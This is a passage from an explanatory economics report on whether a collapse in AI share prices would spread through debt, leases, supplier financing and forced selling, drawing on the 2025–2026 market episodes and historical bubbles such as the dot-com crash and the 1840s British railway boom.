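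Tax cuts or extra public spending could replace some of the lost demand, but the government's finances are also weaker than in 2000, when it had a budget surplus. For 2026 the IMF expected a deficit of about 7.5% of output.

Lower interest rates would help some technology companies more than others. They do little to make a company buy more equipment when it already owns more than it can use, which is partly why spending on networks kept falling after the Fed cut rates in 2001. A software company whose customers had postponed purchases could recover much sooner than a chipmaker whose customers had overbuilt.

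## How debt and forced selling spread a fall

An investor who buys AI shares with savings bears the whole loss if the shares halve in price, and may spend less afterwards. If the investor borrowed to buy the shares, or an AI company borrowed to build its data centers, some of the loss can pass to lenders. Lenders that lose money may then lend less to unrelated companies, and investors who have to repay loans may sell their shares in those companies.

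### Why losses grow when lenders bear them

Suppose a lender has 100 in loans, funded by 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own capital. A data-center developer defaults and the lender loses 2, leaving 98 in loans and 8 of capital. If its capital must equal at least 10% of its loans, it can now keep only 80 in loans, so it has to cut lending by 18, nine times its loss. Software companies would then find it harder to renew loans that came due. The lender could avoid the cuts by raising 1.8 of new capital, but investors are often reluctant to provide money after a loss. A lender with the same loans but 15 of capital would have 13 left after the loss and would not have to cut lending.

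*Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, covers stock and housing bubbles in 17 countries since 1870. They counted a rise as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices climbed well above their trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They compared income per person in the recessions that followed, separating bubbles that came with a credit boom, meaning unusually fast growth in bank lending, from those that didn't. Recessions after stock bubbles with a credit boom were deeper and had slower recoveries, while those after stock bubbles without one were much like any other. Housing bubbles with credit booms did the most damage.

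The dot-com crash fits the milder type. Telephone companies had borrowed heavily, and WorldCom alone owed around $40 billion when it went bankrupt, but no large US bank failed and the recession was short.

By this measure, the AI boom does not look like a credit boom either, so far. US business debt has been shrinking slowly relative to output, though it is still high by historical standards, and household debt relative to output is below its long-run median, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's November *Financial Stability Report*. But Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured bank loans to the whole economy, while AI companies borrow mostly through bonds and from investment funds, so this measure could miss a dangerous build-up of debt in one industry.

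### From cash to borrowed money

In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said that debt was not financing the AI boom, so a correction would hurt shareholders without necessarily damaging banks. That fairly described the previous few years, when the large cloud companies paid for most data centers out of their profits, but it was soon out of date. A month later Philip Jefferson, a senior Fed official, said that AI companies might be borrowing more and that losses could grow if sentiment shifted, Treasury Today reported. In December the Bank of England cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

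Borrowing then surged in 2026. Morningstar reports that the Bank of England expects the large cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year, more than double the 2025 total. That would be about 8% of all bonds from investment-grade companies, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. The Fed, which counts a wider group of borrowers, found that debt tied to advanced computing made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout*).

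| What the figure covers | Amount | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds the large cloud companies will issue in 2026 | over $305 billion | Bank of England |
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, up to October | over $680 billion | Federal Reserve |
| Public debt outstanding for advanced computing, October | over $1.1 trillion | Federal Reserve |
| Leases not yet started, purchase contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies | over $3 trillion | Federal Reserve |
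| Debt and similar commitments at six large cloud companies | just over $4 trillion | Bank of England |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count the same promises more than once. The seven companies also had about $800 billion of ordinary debt. Fed governor Michael Barr expected them to pass that level by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that they had already passed it by mid-year.

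Riskier AI companies are also borrowing, through high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because default is more likely. By June, AI companies had issued 41% of this year's new US high-yield bonds, not counting bonds that only replaced old ones. At the end of 2025, AI companies made up 1% of JP Morgan's high-yield index. They also use private credit, loans from investment funds instead of banks. The Bank of England cited an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that private credit's share of AI investment finance rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025.

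Most of this debt is new, so its total is still modest relative to the financial system. At the end of 2025, the five largest data center builders accounted for only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade debt. Lenders would probably bear more of the losses if a bust came later.

Higher interest rates add to the strain. The Fed raised its main rate in September 2026, and at its October meeting nearly all officials thought further increases would likely be appropriate, according to 中财网's *美联储纪要鹰声大作* (2026), a Chinese report on the minutes. Companies refinancing old loans would then pay more interest, perhaps just as investors were losing faith in AI.

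### Leases and guarantees that do not count as debt

A cloud company can get a data center without borrowing for it. A developer sets up a separate company, often called a special purpose vehicle, which borrows to build the data center. The cloud company signs a long lease, and the promised rent helps the vehicle get the loan. Under US accounting rules, the cloud company records the lease as a liability only when the lease starts, which may be years later. Some cloud companies also promise to make up the difference if the building is worth less than an agreed amount when they leave.

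Suppose a vehicle borrows 80 at 7% interest to build a data center costing 100. It owes 5.6 a year in interest and collects 8 in rent from a cloud company. After five years the cloud company leaves, and the best new offer is a rent of 5, so the vehicle can no longer pay its lenders. It sells the building for 40, and the lenders lose 40. If the cloud company had guaranteed a value of 70, it would have to pay 30, and the lenders would lose only 10. The guarantee shifts most of the lenders' loss to a company whose shares would probably be falling too.

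More than $1 trillion of the commitments the Fed found were leases that had not started. Over $2 trillion were guarantees of this kind and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. These are maximum amounts, not reduced for payments due many years ahead, and companies would make many of the payments in the ordinary course of business. The Bank of England's $4 trillion also includes purchase commitments and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Faisal points out that the $4 trillion is not an estimate of losses.

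The losses could be large if data centers lose their value before their loans are repaid. Much of the debt so far runs for more than ten years and pays for buildings, which may lose value if they cannot house the latest chips. Chips lose their commercial value much sooner, and JP Morgan estimates that buying them will take over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. Estimates of how long chips stay useful differ. Shortages have kept older chips in demand, but rapid improvement could make them obsolete, and a bust would end the shortages.

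High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-credit funds hold the riskier parts of the developers' debt. The private-credit funds have also lent heavily to software firms, so a fund that lost money on data centers might refuse to renew a software firm's loan. But most of these software borrowers are unlisted, and the largest listed software companies have little need for such loans. The effect on listed software shares would therefore probably be smaller than the effect on the industry.

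### When suppliers finance their customers

In the late 1990s Lucent and Nortel promised billions of dollars in loans to telephone companies that bought their equipment. The loans let young companies order more than they could otherwise afford, and the manufacturers reported the orders as sales. Winstar, a Lucent customer that sold wireless internet connections to businesses, went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent declined to lend it more. Lucent lost a customer and much of the money it had lent Winstar.

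AI suppliers more often buy shares in their customers or guarantee the customers' debts. Suppose a chipmaker invests 10 in an AI lab, and the lab spends the 10 on chips that cost 3 to make. The chipmaker reports a profit of 7 and owns a stake worth 10, though its cash has fallen by 3. If the lab fails, the stake becomes worthless and the orders stop. A shareholder who valued the chipmaker at 30 times its profit would have counted the sale as worth 210, and could lose most of that as well as the stake.

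A stake is safer than a loan in that the lab never has to repay it, so the deal cannot by itself push the lab into default. But some deals give customers less support when they need it most. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed AMD's chips and AMD's share price reached certain targets. If AI shares fell, OpenAI might never get the later shares, which would leave it less to spend on chips.

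Chip suppliers also guarantee the future value of chips that smaller companies use as security for loans. Suppose a lender accepts chips as security because their maker guarantees that they will be worth at least 50 in three years. If a glut cuts their price to 20, the maker owes 30. Its sales would be falling at the same time, because customers would be buying cheap used chips instead of new ones. According to 樊, the Fed concluded that these guarantees, combined with shareholdings, could make the large companies far more exposed to a downturn than they appear from the debts on their balance sheets. Fed staff warned policymakers in October that leases and circular deals could magnify losses if AI returns disappointed.

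Not every supplier-financed deal creates false demand. A lab with paying customers may need more chips than it can afford today, and its supplier may be well placed to judge its prospects. The Lucent comparison applies only when the customer could not have paid without the supplier's help, and it is often impossible to tell from public accounts which customers those are.

### How borrowing forces investors to sell

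Tobias Adrian, head of the IMF's capital markets department, said at a conference in June that "there's leverage by the borrowers and there's leverage by the investors" (ChannelNews, *AI boom sparks warning from top economists as financial risks mount*). Leverage means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own money could buy. Investors' leverage spreads a fall faster than companies' debts, because lenders can demand money from an investor within a day.

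US rules let an investor borrow up to half the price of most shares. The investor's own stake must then be at least 25% of the shares' value, and many brokers require more. An investor who puts in $50 and borrows $50 can buy $100 of AI shares. If the shares fall 40%, they are worth $60 and the investor's stake is $10, or about 17%. The broker then makes a margin call, a demand to restore the stake to 25%. The investor can pay in $5 or sell $20 of the shares, a third of what remains. An investor who has no spare cash and expects AI shares to recover may instead raise the $5 by selling shares in a software company.

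#### Funds that promise a multiple of the daily return

Some exchange-traded funds promise two or three times an index's return each day. To do this, they must sell after every fall and buy after every rise. A fund with assets of 100 that promises twice the return needs exposure of 200. If the index falls 10%, the fund loses 20, which leaves assets of 80 and exposure of 180. It now needs exposure of only 160, so it must sell 20 that day.

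| Daily promise | Assets after a 10% fall | Exposure after | Exposure needed | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the return | 80 | 180 | 160 | 20 |
| Three times the return | 70 | 270 | 210 | 60 |
| The opposite of the return | 110 | −90 | −110 | 20 |

The last row is a fund that gains when shares fall. It too has to sell, because its bet against the index must grow along with its assets. For every type,

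amount traded = L × (L − 1) × assets × index return,

where L is the promised multiple and a negative result means selling.

The Bank of England put US funds of this kind at about $200 billion in July, compared with about $15 trillion in ordinary exchange-traded equity funds. If all of them promised twice the return on the shares they track, and those shares fell 10% in a day, the funds would sell $40 billion, less than 0.1% of the US stock market. Even if each dollar of sales lowered the market's value by $5, as Gabaix and Koijen estimated for money leaving shares, the market would lose about 0.3%, so forced sales by these funds could not cause a broad crash.

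Leveraged funds could still hurt particular shares, since they have grown fastest in AI stocks and usually trade near the end of the day. How far the damage spreads depends on what they hold. A fund that doubles Nvidia's return sells only its exposure to Nvidia, while one that doubles the Nasdaq-100 also sells exposure to software and internet companies. The Bank saw similarities with the summer of 2024, when leveraged trading substantially amplified a sell-off.

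#### Hedge funds that sell what they can

Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated funds for wealthy and professional investors, can spread a fall further because they borrow against many kinds of assets. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own money, borrows $200 million, and holds $150 million each of AI shares and software shares. If the AI shares fall 20%, the fund loses $30 million. It then has $70 million of its own money and $270 million of shares, almost four times as much. If its lenders allow only three times, it can hold $210 million of shares and must sell $60 million. Selling AI shares would lower their price further, so it may instead sell two fifths of its software shares, although nothing has changed at the software companies. Other funds that hold the same shares then take losses and face demands from their own lenders.

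Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo described such a chain in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*. Hedge funds that picked shares with similar computer models lost heavily over three days, while the market as a whole barely moved. They argued that at least one large fund sold in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on other investments, and that its sales hurt every fund with similar holdings. Much of the loss reversed the next day. Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' trades and inferred them by simulating a typical strategy, so the trigger remains uncertain.

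The funds of 2007 also bet against shares by borrowing and selling them. Closing such a bet means buying the shares back, which raises their price. A hedge fund that owned chipmakers and bet against software companies would therefore push software shares up as it closed its positions. Some funds probably held that combination after software's slump early in 2026, so the effect of forced selling on software is hard to predict.

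In July the Bank of England reported that banks' hedge-fund desks were lending a record amount for share trading, up about 40% in a year, and that positions were increasingly concentrated in areas such as chips. Part of the increase may reflect higher share prices, which let funds borrow more against the same holdings. The Fed found that hedge-fund leverage was at its highest since its data began in 2013 and was concentrated in a small number of funds.

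When AI shares fell in the autumn, some hedge funds cut their borrowing and made the falls worse, but the effect on other markets was small. The Bank of England warned that in a more severe shock, funds might sell government bonds to cover losses on shares. That would raise bond yields, and therefore the return that investors demand on all shares. According to the Bank, hedge funds reducing their debts contributed to a similar rise in French government bond yields this year, though little of it spread to other countries' bonds.

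#### Withdrawals from funds

A fund without debt may also have to sell if its investors withdraw their money. Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford studied US mutual funds from 1980 to 2004 in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets* (2007). Shares that many struggling funds were selling at the same time fell, then recovered over the following months. Malcolm Wardlaw later showed that a popular measure of this selling pressure included each share's own return, and that correcting this made the effect much smaller. As with sales by index funds, the evidence suggests that forced selling lowers the share prices of healthy companies only temporarily.

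Private-credit funds cannot sell their loans quickly, so some limit how much investors may withdraw. The Bank of England reported in July that withdrawal requests were high at several funds open to ordinary savers, and the Fed found in November that some funds were still restricting withdrawals. These limits prevent hurried sales of data-center loans. But an investor who needs cash and cannot withdraw it from one fund will get it elsewhere, and listed technology shares are among the easiest things to sell.

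### How much of the loss lenders could absorb

The best argument that debt would not spread a fall is that the biggest borrowers can afford what they owe. Most of the five companies that the Bank of England tracked in July had low debts and credit ratings of AA− or higher, and investors had bought their bonds readily. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August that companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing, and that he was "not as worried" about leverage for now, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Torsten Slok, an economist at the asset manager Apollo, noted that the data-center boom was less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of output. It would be more than half that size if spending reached the average of 3.6% a year that Van Nieuwerburgh expects.

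US banks also have more capital than before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Fed found it near historic highs. The largest banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers, private-credit funds and the utilities that supply them with power. Much of that is lending to strong companies. Losing a tenth of the total would cost about $100 billion, less than US banks as a group earn in a typical year. But the banks have large unrealized losses on bonds and other fixed-rate assets, and those losses would grow if long-term interest rates rose.

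These strengths do less to protect developers and AI labs, whose finances are much weaker than those of Microsoft or Alphabet. The funds that lend to them also disclose less than banks do. Barr warned that this opacity can make sell-offs worse, because investors who do not know where the risky loans are may sell everything that might contain them. At the Fed's October meeting, most officials noted that AI debt was growing fast and that much of it was complex and opaque. According to 东方财富网's *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (2026), they judged that the financial system might amplify a shock slightly more than usual, and saw high asset prices and hedge-fund leverage as the main weaknesses and banks and household finances as the main protection.

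In a Fed survey of 23 market professionals in September and October, 87% named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring. Their answers also covered high share prices and AI-driven cyberattacks, so the figure doesn't show how many were worried about debt.

The Bank of England's scenario for an AI bust gives some idea of how much credit could add to the damage. Along with the 45% fall in US shares, the staff assumed that the extra interest companies pay compared with governments would rise by 3.5 percentage points. British output fell by 2.2% in the scenario, with more expensive credit causing about half of the loss and lower share prices 36%. The Bank judged that UK banks could cope because they had withstood harsher conditions in earlier stress tests. American households own far more shares relative to their income than British ones, so the direct loss of wealth would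 probably account for more of the damage in the United States.

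## When other technology stocks gain as AI stocks fall

Withdrawals from index funds, higher required returns, cancelled orders and forced selling all push other technology shares down along with AI shares. But many technology companies buy AI or compete with it, so news that hurts the companies selling AI can make these companies more valuable. This is the main reason an AI bust might stay within AI companies, and the strength of the effect depends on why investors lose faith in AI.

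### Why a supplier's loss can be a customer's gain

A software company with revenue of 100 that spends 10 on AI models and 70 on everything else makes a profit of 20. If the price of AI falls 80%, its AI bill drops to 2 and its profit rises to 28, a gain of 40%. But its competitors get the same saving. If they cut their prices and the company has to pass on half of its saving to customers, its profit rises only to 24. If it has to pass on all of it, its profit stays at 20.

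Shares in a company that AI threatens can rise even if its current profit doesn't change. Suppose a software firm would be worth 100 if AI did not affect its business and 50 if AI tools took over half of it. Investors who saw a 40% chance of that loss would pay 80 for the firm. If AI then disappointed and they lowered the chance to 10%, they would pay 95, almost 19% more. The companies that investors had marked down most because of AI would have the most to regain.

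### Four ways AI hopes could deflate

The table gives the likely first effect of each kind of bad news on four groups of shares.

| What happens | Chipmakers | Large cloud companies | Software companies | Rest of the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes cheap and widely available | Fall, because each task needs fewer chips, unless use grows enough to make up for it | Mixed: they earn less on each AI task but need to build less | Most gain from lower costs; those that cheap AI can replace lose | Gains a little, because companies that use AI pay less for it |
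| AI fails to earn enough | Fall furthest, because customers cut orders | Fall, because data centers earn too little, though building less saves cash | Those that AI threatened gain; those that counted on selling AI features lose | Loses the savings it hoped for, and falls further if spending cuts slow the economy |
| Data-center building is blocked | Fall, because customers have nowhere to install new chips | Mixed: existing computing capacity becomes more valuable, but growth slows | Those that AI threatened gain time; heavy users of AI pay more | Builders and makers of power equipment fall; most others barely move |
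| Financing dries up | Fall, because AI labs and data-center developers stop ordering | Fall, though they can pay for more from their own cash than weaker rivals can | Most fall, because investors demand higher returns and loans cost more | Falls for the same reasons |

Whether cheap AI helps or hurts chipmakers depends on how much more AI people use. Demand for chips is roughly the amount of AI people use multiplied by the chips needed for each unit of use. If better software cuts the chips needed per unit by 90%, use has to grow tenfold to keep chip sales where they were. Investors can see the saving on the day a new model comes out, but they have to guess how much use will grow.

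Other technology shares are most exposed when the cause is a financing squeeze, because it raises the return investors demand even on shares that have nothing to do with AI. The other three causes can also lead to a financing squeeze. For example, if AI companies earned too little, lenders would probably become more cautious, and software shares that had risen on the early news could then fall.

### Three episodes

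Chip and software shares moved in clearly different directions on three recent occasions. The table's figures for 2025 come mainly from Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), those for early 2026 from Reuters' *Teetering US tech trade puts anchor on market as Nvidia test looms* (2026), and those for July from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

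| | 27 January 2025 | 1 January to 24 February 2026 | 1 and 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A cheap Chinese AI model | AI tools that might replace business software | No single cause; investors took profits on chip shares |
| Length | One day | About eight weeks | Two days |
| Chip shares | −9% | +7% | −11% |
| Software shares | Salesforce and Intuit up during the day | −23% | +3% on 1 July |
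| Large cloud companies | Alphabet −4%, Microsoft −2%, Amazon flat, Meta +2% | Microsoft nearly −20%, Amazon about −10% | Meta +3%; Microsoft +3% on 1 July |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | About flat | −0.2% |

#### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 on 20 January 2025. In mathematics and science tests, R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading model at the time. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for an early version of o1. DeepSeek also reported training costs far below those of American models, although later analyses questioned its figures.

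Shares reacted a week later, after the app had become popular and analysts had studied the model. On Monday 27 January Nvidia fell 17%. The Nasdaq Composite lost 3.1%, but the Dow rose 0.65% and six of the 11 S&P 500 sectors gained, led by consumer staples, which rose 2.85%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as AI stocks tumble* (2025). Milwaukee Independent reported that most US stocks rose that day.

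Losses followed companies' dependence on AI more closely than their sector. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, reported that the power producer Vistra fell 28% and Constellation Energy fell 21%. Their shares had soared on hopes of selling electricity to data centers. Duke Energy and Southern, two more conventional power companies, rose. Apple, whose lag in AI had worried investors over the previous year, gained 3.3%. NBC Connecticut reported that the software companies Salesforce and Intuit were also heading for gains.

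The gains for AI's customers seem to have been real but small. *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (Zhao, 2026) compares US companies that discussed generative AI on investor calls in 2023 and 2024 with those that did not, excluding AI suppliers. In a 2025 draft, Zhao estimated that the first group's shares beat the second's by 1.2% between 21 and 28 January, after adjusting for company size and valuation. The gain was larger at companies short of money and at those with secrets to protect, which fits the idea that a free model they could run on their own computers helped them. The gain did not reverse over the following month.

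Zhao valued the gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies. Nvidia alone lost around $600 billion on 27 January, so the customers' gains offset only about a third of one supplier's loss. The 1.2% is also a difference between two groups, so it could appear even if both had fallen.

Investors' first guess about chip demand was wrong, or at least early. Taboga notes that Nvidia's sales for February to April rose from $44 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers with many AI models, weekly use grew from about half a trillion tokens to 58 trillion in the eighteen months after R1's release. Part of that growth must reflect OpenRouter's own popularity, but Nvidia's sales also suggest growing demand. Chipmakers may therefore recover sooner from a deflation caused by cheap AI than from one with any other cause, provided use keeps growing this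 quickly.

R1 was unusual because the surprise was its low cost. A stronger model normally helps the shares most closely tied to AI. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) studied 29 releases by leading developers and found that shares with high sensitivity to AI beat those with low sensitivity by an average of 1.7% from the release day to five trading days later. The gap was 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

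Taboga's comparison of R1 with a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, shows how much the type of news matters. Moonshot AI released K3 on 16 July 2026. It came close to the best American models, but cost only 29% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to run through a standard set of tests. Between 15 and 17 July, the S&P 500 again lost 1.5%. Nvidia lost only 4.6%, and the worst falls were at two of Moonshot's Chinese rivals, Zhipu AI (−35%) and MiniMax (−17%), which sell similar models and have few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, lost about 1%.

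Taboga concludes that a company's exposure depends on what else it has, such as customers, computing capacity and products built around the model. By that reasoning, a rival model threatens a listed AI lab more than it threatens Microsoft. The American evidence fits less well, since Alphabet lost 6.5% and Meta 5.2%, both more than Nvidia. Taboga does not treat the moves as effects of the release, because chip shares were already falling that week and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed.

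#### The software slump of early 2026

In early 2026 software shares fell because investors feared that AI would work well enough to replace software companies' products. On 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins, ready-made sets of instructions and data that let its AI model Claude do sales, marketing and project-management work, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026). Shares in companies that sell software for those tasks had already started the year badly, and they dropped further. By 6 February an index of North American software shares had lost more than 20% since January, while the S&P 500 was flat, S&P Global reported. By 24 February Salesforce had lost 30% and Intuit about 46%.

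Chip shares rose over the same weeks, since better AI tools need more computing. According to 凤凰网, hedge funds' favorite strategy at the time was to hold more chip shares and fewer software shares than the market as a whole. If investors were treating the two groups as opposite bets on AI, a loss of faith in AI should lift software shares.

Not every technology stock would gain if AI stocks fell. Microsoft's shares fell both because investors thought AI might damage its software business and because they doubted that its huge spending on data centers would pay off. An AI bust would ease the worry about software but confirm the doubts about spending. The same doubts also weighed on the shares of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

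Software shares also fell on the days when AI shares fell. On 3 February a fund of software shares lost 4.6% and the PHLX chip index lost 2.1%, while *Stock Market Update* recorded gains of 3.3% for energy companies and 1.7% for consumer staples. The next day the chipmaker AMD dropped 17% despite beating profit forecasts. The chip index lost 4.4% and the software fund 1.8%, according to Briefing.com's *After Hours Report*, yet the Dow rose 0.5%. On both days investors favored companies outside technology over other technology companies.

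The technology sector fell about 10% between late October 2025 and late February 2026, while materials and energy companies each gained more than 20%. The S&P 500 ended roughly where it had started, so the fall hurt investors in technology funds but had little effect on those in funds that track the whole index.

#### The chip slide of July 2026

The PHLX chip index lost 6.3% on 1 July and 5.4% on 2 July, a combined 11.4% that Constantin rounded up to 12%. The official technology sector lost only 3.3% over the two days because Apple gained 6.7%, and the equal-weighted S&P 500 rose about 1%. The Dow closed at a record 52,900 on 2 July, helped by health-care companies and Apple.

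Constantin saw investors moving from companies that build AI infrastructure to companies that sell AI to businesses. The software fund's 3% gain on 1 July fits that view, but some other gains had separate causes. Meta rose 8.8% that day after Bloomberg reported that the company planned to rent out AI computing capacity, which does not suggest doubt about AI. It lost more than half of the gain the next day. Apple rose on 2 July after a report that it had told suppliers to prepare 10 million foldable iPhones.

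Apple was also lobbying for permission to buy memory chips from a Chinese company. The news hurt existing memory makers, and Sandisk's stock fell 14%. Apple and its memory suppliers have opposite interests here, because cheaper memory would raise Apple's profit on each phone.

The two days were the start of a longer slide. Chip shares rebounded on 6 July while investors sold some of the safer shares they had just bought. By 17 July the chip index had fallen more than 20% from its 22 June record, according to E*TRADE's *Chip retreat weighs on market* (2026). By 28 July it had lost nearly 23% since the start of the month. The S&P 500 ended July just below 7,500, almost exactly where it ended June. The whole month is therefore better evidence for containment than its first two days, and it meets the test of a 20% fall in AI-related stocks while the broader market held up.

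Software stocks helped on several of those days. On 27 July the chip index lost 2.2% and the software fund gained 3.3%, according to Briefing.com's *Weekly Wrap* (2026). Some of the buying of software stocks may have come from hedge funds closing their bets against them.

The pattern broke on 29 July, when the chip index lost 5.3%, the Dow fell 2.2% and industrial companies lost 3.2%. Oil prices jumped 6.5% that day, and hopes for easier interest rates faded during the Federal Reserve chair's press conference. The next day Microsoft gained 15.5% on strong results and the chip index rose 8.2%, while consumer staples lost 2.2% and health-care companies 1.7%. Investors had also learned that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large AI holdings, had sold all its listed shares after steep losses, and some took this as a sign that the worst of the selling was over.

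### When the offset would fail

All three episodes took place while AI companies' profits were still growing and the S&P 500 was near its highs or had recently reached them. No large buyer of AI chips cut its plans because of them, so suppliers kept the orders they would lose in a real bust. The episodes were also too short for falling share prices to slow consumer spending. They show how investors sort winners from losers when they doubt one part of the AI business, which is milder than losing faith in AI as a whole.

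Rotation also needs investors who want to stay in shares. Observers disagreed about whether investors did so even on the DeepSeek day. *Market snapshot* from interactive investor described a move into safer shares, while CME Group described a flight from risk into US government bonds. Both probably happened, since most stocks rose and bond yields fell. In a deeper fall, fewer sellers could choose to stay in shares. For example, a hedge fund that sells chip shares to repay a lender can't use that money to buy software shares.

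Sellers also had fewer cheap shares to move into in 2026 than in 2000. But software shares had become cheaper after their slump, which may be one reason they again held up better than chip shares in November.

Even a company that benefits from an AI disappointment can lose value if its shares are expensive and investors start to require a higher return. In the earlier example, the threatened software firm rises from 80 to 95 when investors stop worrying about AI. If the same bust raised the required return from 7% to 8%, which takes a quarter off the value of a company growing at 4% a year, the firm would end up worth about 71, 11% less than before the bust. If the required return rose by only half a point, the firm would be worth about 81, almost the same as before.

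## How other technology booms ended

The dot-com crash took more than a year to reach most of the market, and a recession and accounting frauds helped it spread. One case can't show whether that is typical. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) looks at all comparable US booms from 1928 to 2012, not just those that ended in famous busts. It sorts listed companies into 48 industries and counts a boom when an industry's shares at least doubled within two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. It also requires a large gain over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump.

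"Bubbles for Fama" found that 21 of 40 booms ended in a crash, defined as a price fall of at least 40% at some point in the following two years. The average industry had a 14% chance of such a crash in any two years, so a crash was much more likely after a boom. Larger booms were riskier, and 80% of the 15 industries that had gained at least 150% crashed.

Several technology booms continued after passing the test. Software shares passed it in August 1978 and returned another 128% over the next two years. They passed it again in October 1992 and returned 42%. The software boom that passed it in March 1999 crashed, but only after prices had risen a further 59%.

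The booms that crashed differed from the others in a few ways. Price gains had sped up and prices had become more volatile in the final year, more companies had sold new shares, younger companies' shares had risen most, and the stock market as a whole was expensive. Sales growth was high in both groups, which weakens the argument that fast-growing sales protect AI shares. AI chip shares match at least one of the warning signs, since their rise sped up sharply in the first half of 2026. But Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven traits on only 40 booms, and only a few of the differences survived the strictest correction for chance.

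### What the rest of the market did

The whole US stock market returned nothing, on average, in the two years after a boom, compared with a normal gain of about 20%. After the 21 booms that crashed, it lost an average of 13%. Greenwood and colleagues list each industry's return before and after subtracting the market's, and the market's return is the difference between the two.

| Market's return over the two years | Number of crashes | Examples, with the year of the boom |
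|---|---|---|
| Gain of 10% to 36% | 5 | Tobacco 1961, oil 1980, construction 1980 |
| Loss of 7% to 19% | 8 | Entertainment 1972, software 1999, coal 2008 |
| Loss of 24% to 49% | 8 | Utilities 1929, machinery 1936, steel 2007 |

The market was lower two years later in 16 of the 21 cases, so the dot-com crash was not unusual in this respect. The five gains are weak evidence that the busts stayed contained, because the figures miss falls that had reversed by the end of the two years. The S&P 500 fell 28% between December 1961 and June 1962, during a slump in tobacco shares, and 27% between November 1980 and August 1982, during a slump in oil shares. It recovered both times before the two years were up.

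A crash in one industry doesn't always cause the market's fall. Coal and steel shares collapsed in 2008 because a banking crisis had cut demand sharply everywhere. The 21 crashes also fall into only eight periods, five of them in 1999 and 2000, so they are far fewer than 21 independent cases. The same study found 107 sector booms in 31 other countries, about half of which crashed. Local stock markets lost roughly 25% in those crashes, but many of them happened during the same two worldwide falls, after 2000 and in 2008.

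### Why some busts do more damage

The economic historians William Quinn and John Turner argue in *The Bubble Triangle*, the first chapter of their book *Boom and Bust* (2020), that the damage from a bust depends on how much money investors have put into the bubble and how closely the asset is tied to the rest of the economy. The damage can spread through a failed company's suppliers, but it more often spreads through banks.

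Quinn and Turner studied 12 bubbles since 1719. In each, many new companies or securities were launched, and prices at least doubled in under three years, then fell by at least half within the next three. Financial crises followed six of the bubbles. Four of the 12 grew around new technology. Crises followed two of those, the railway boom of the 1840s and the American boom of the 1920s, but not the bicycle boom of the 1890s or the dot-com boom.

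Brunnermeier and Schnabel (2014) reviewed prominent bubbles from the past 400 years and concluded that the severity of a crisis depends less on the type of asset than on how buyers financed it. The worst crises came when lending was booming, investors had borrowed heavily and financial institutions were also buying. This fits the evidence on credit booms from Jordà, Schularick and Taylor.

The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* adds two American examples. The end of the 1960s boom in electronics shares barely affected the economy, while the railway bust of the 1870s led to the country's longest slump. It reports that bubbles started by government policy do more harm than those started by an invention. By that rule an AI bust should be fairly mild, though the boom of the 1920s also grew around inventions and ended in the Great Depression.

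### British railways in the 1840s

Railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, and railway building at its peak took about 7% of Britain's national income, according to Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync*. That is almost twice the average share of output that Van Nieuwerburgh expects US data centers to take.

Much of the debt in the Victorian railway boom was hidden in partly paid shares. Investors in a new railway company usually paid only a deposit, often a tenth of the price, and promised to pay the rest when the company asked. Someone who paid £20 for ten £20 shares still owed £180. The companies asked for the money over the following years, after prices had begun to fall, so shareholders had to find cash or sell other assets to pay. AI companies are in a similar position because they have signed leases on data centers that have not yet opened, although they are far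 richer than the railway shareholders were.

Railways had strong links to other businesses because they bought iron, coal and labor on a huge scale. Building continued for about two years after share prices peaked, because the companies had already raised or been promised the money. When spending fell, it pushed the economy into recession, as the economist Paul Krugman points out. Property Chronicle dates the steepest fall in railway shares to 1847–49.

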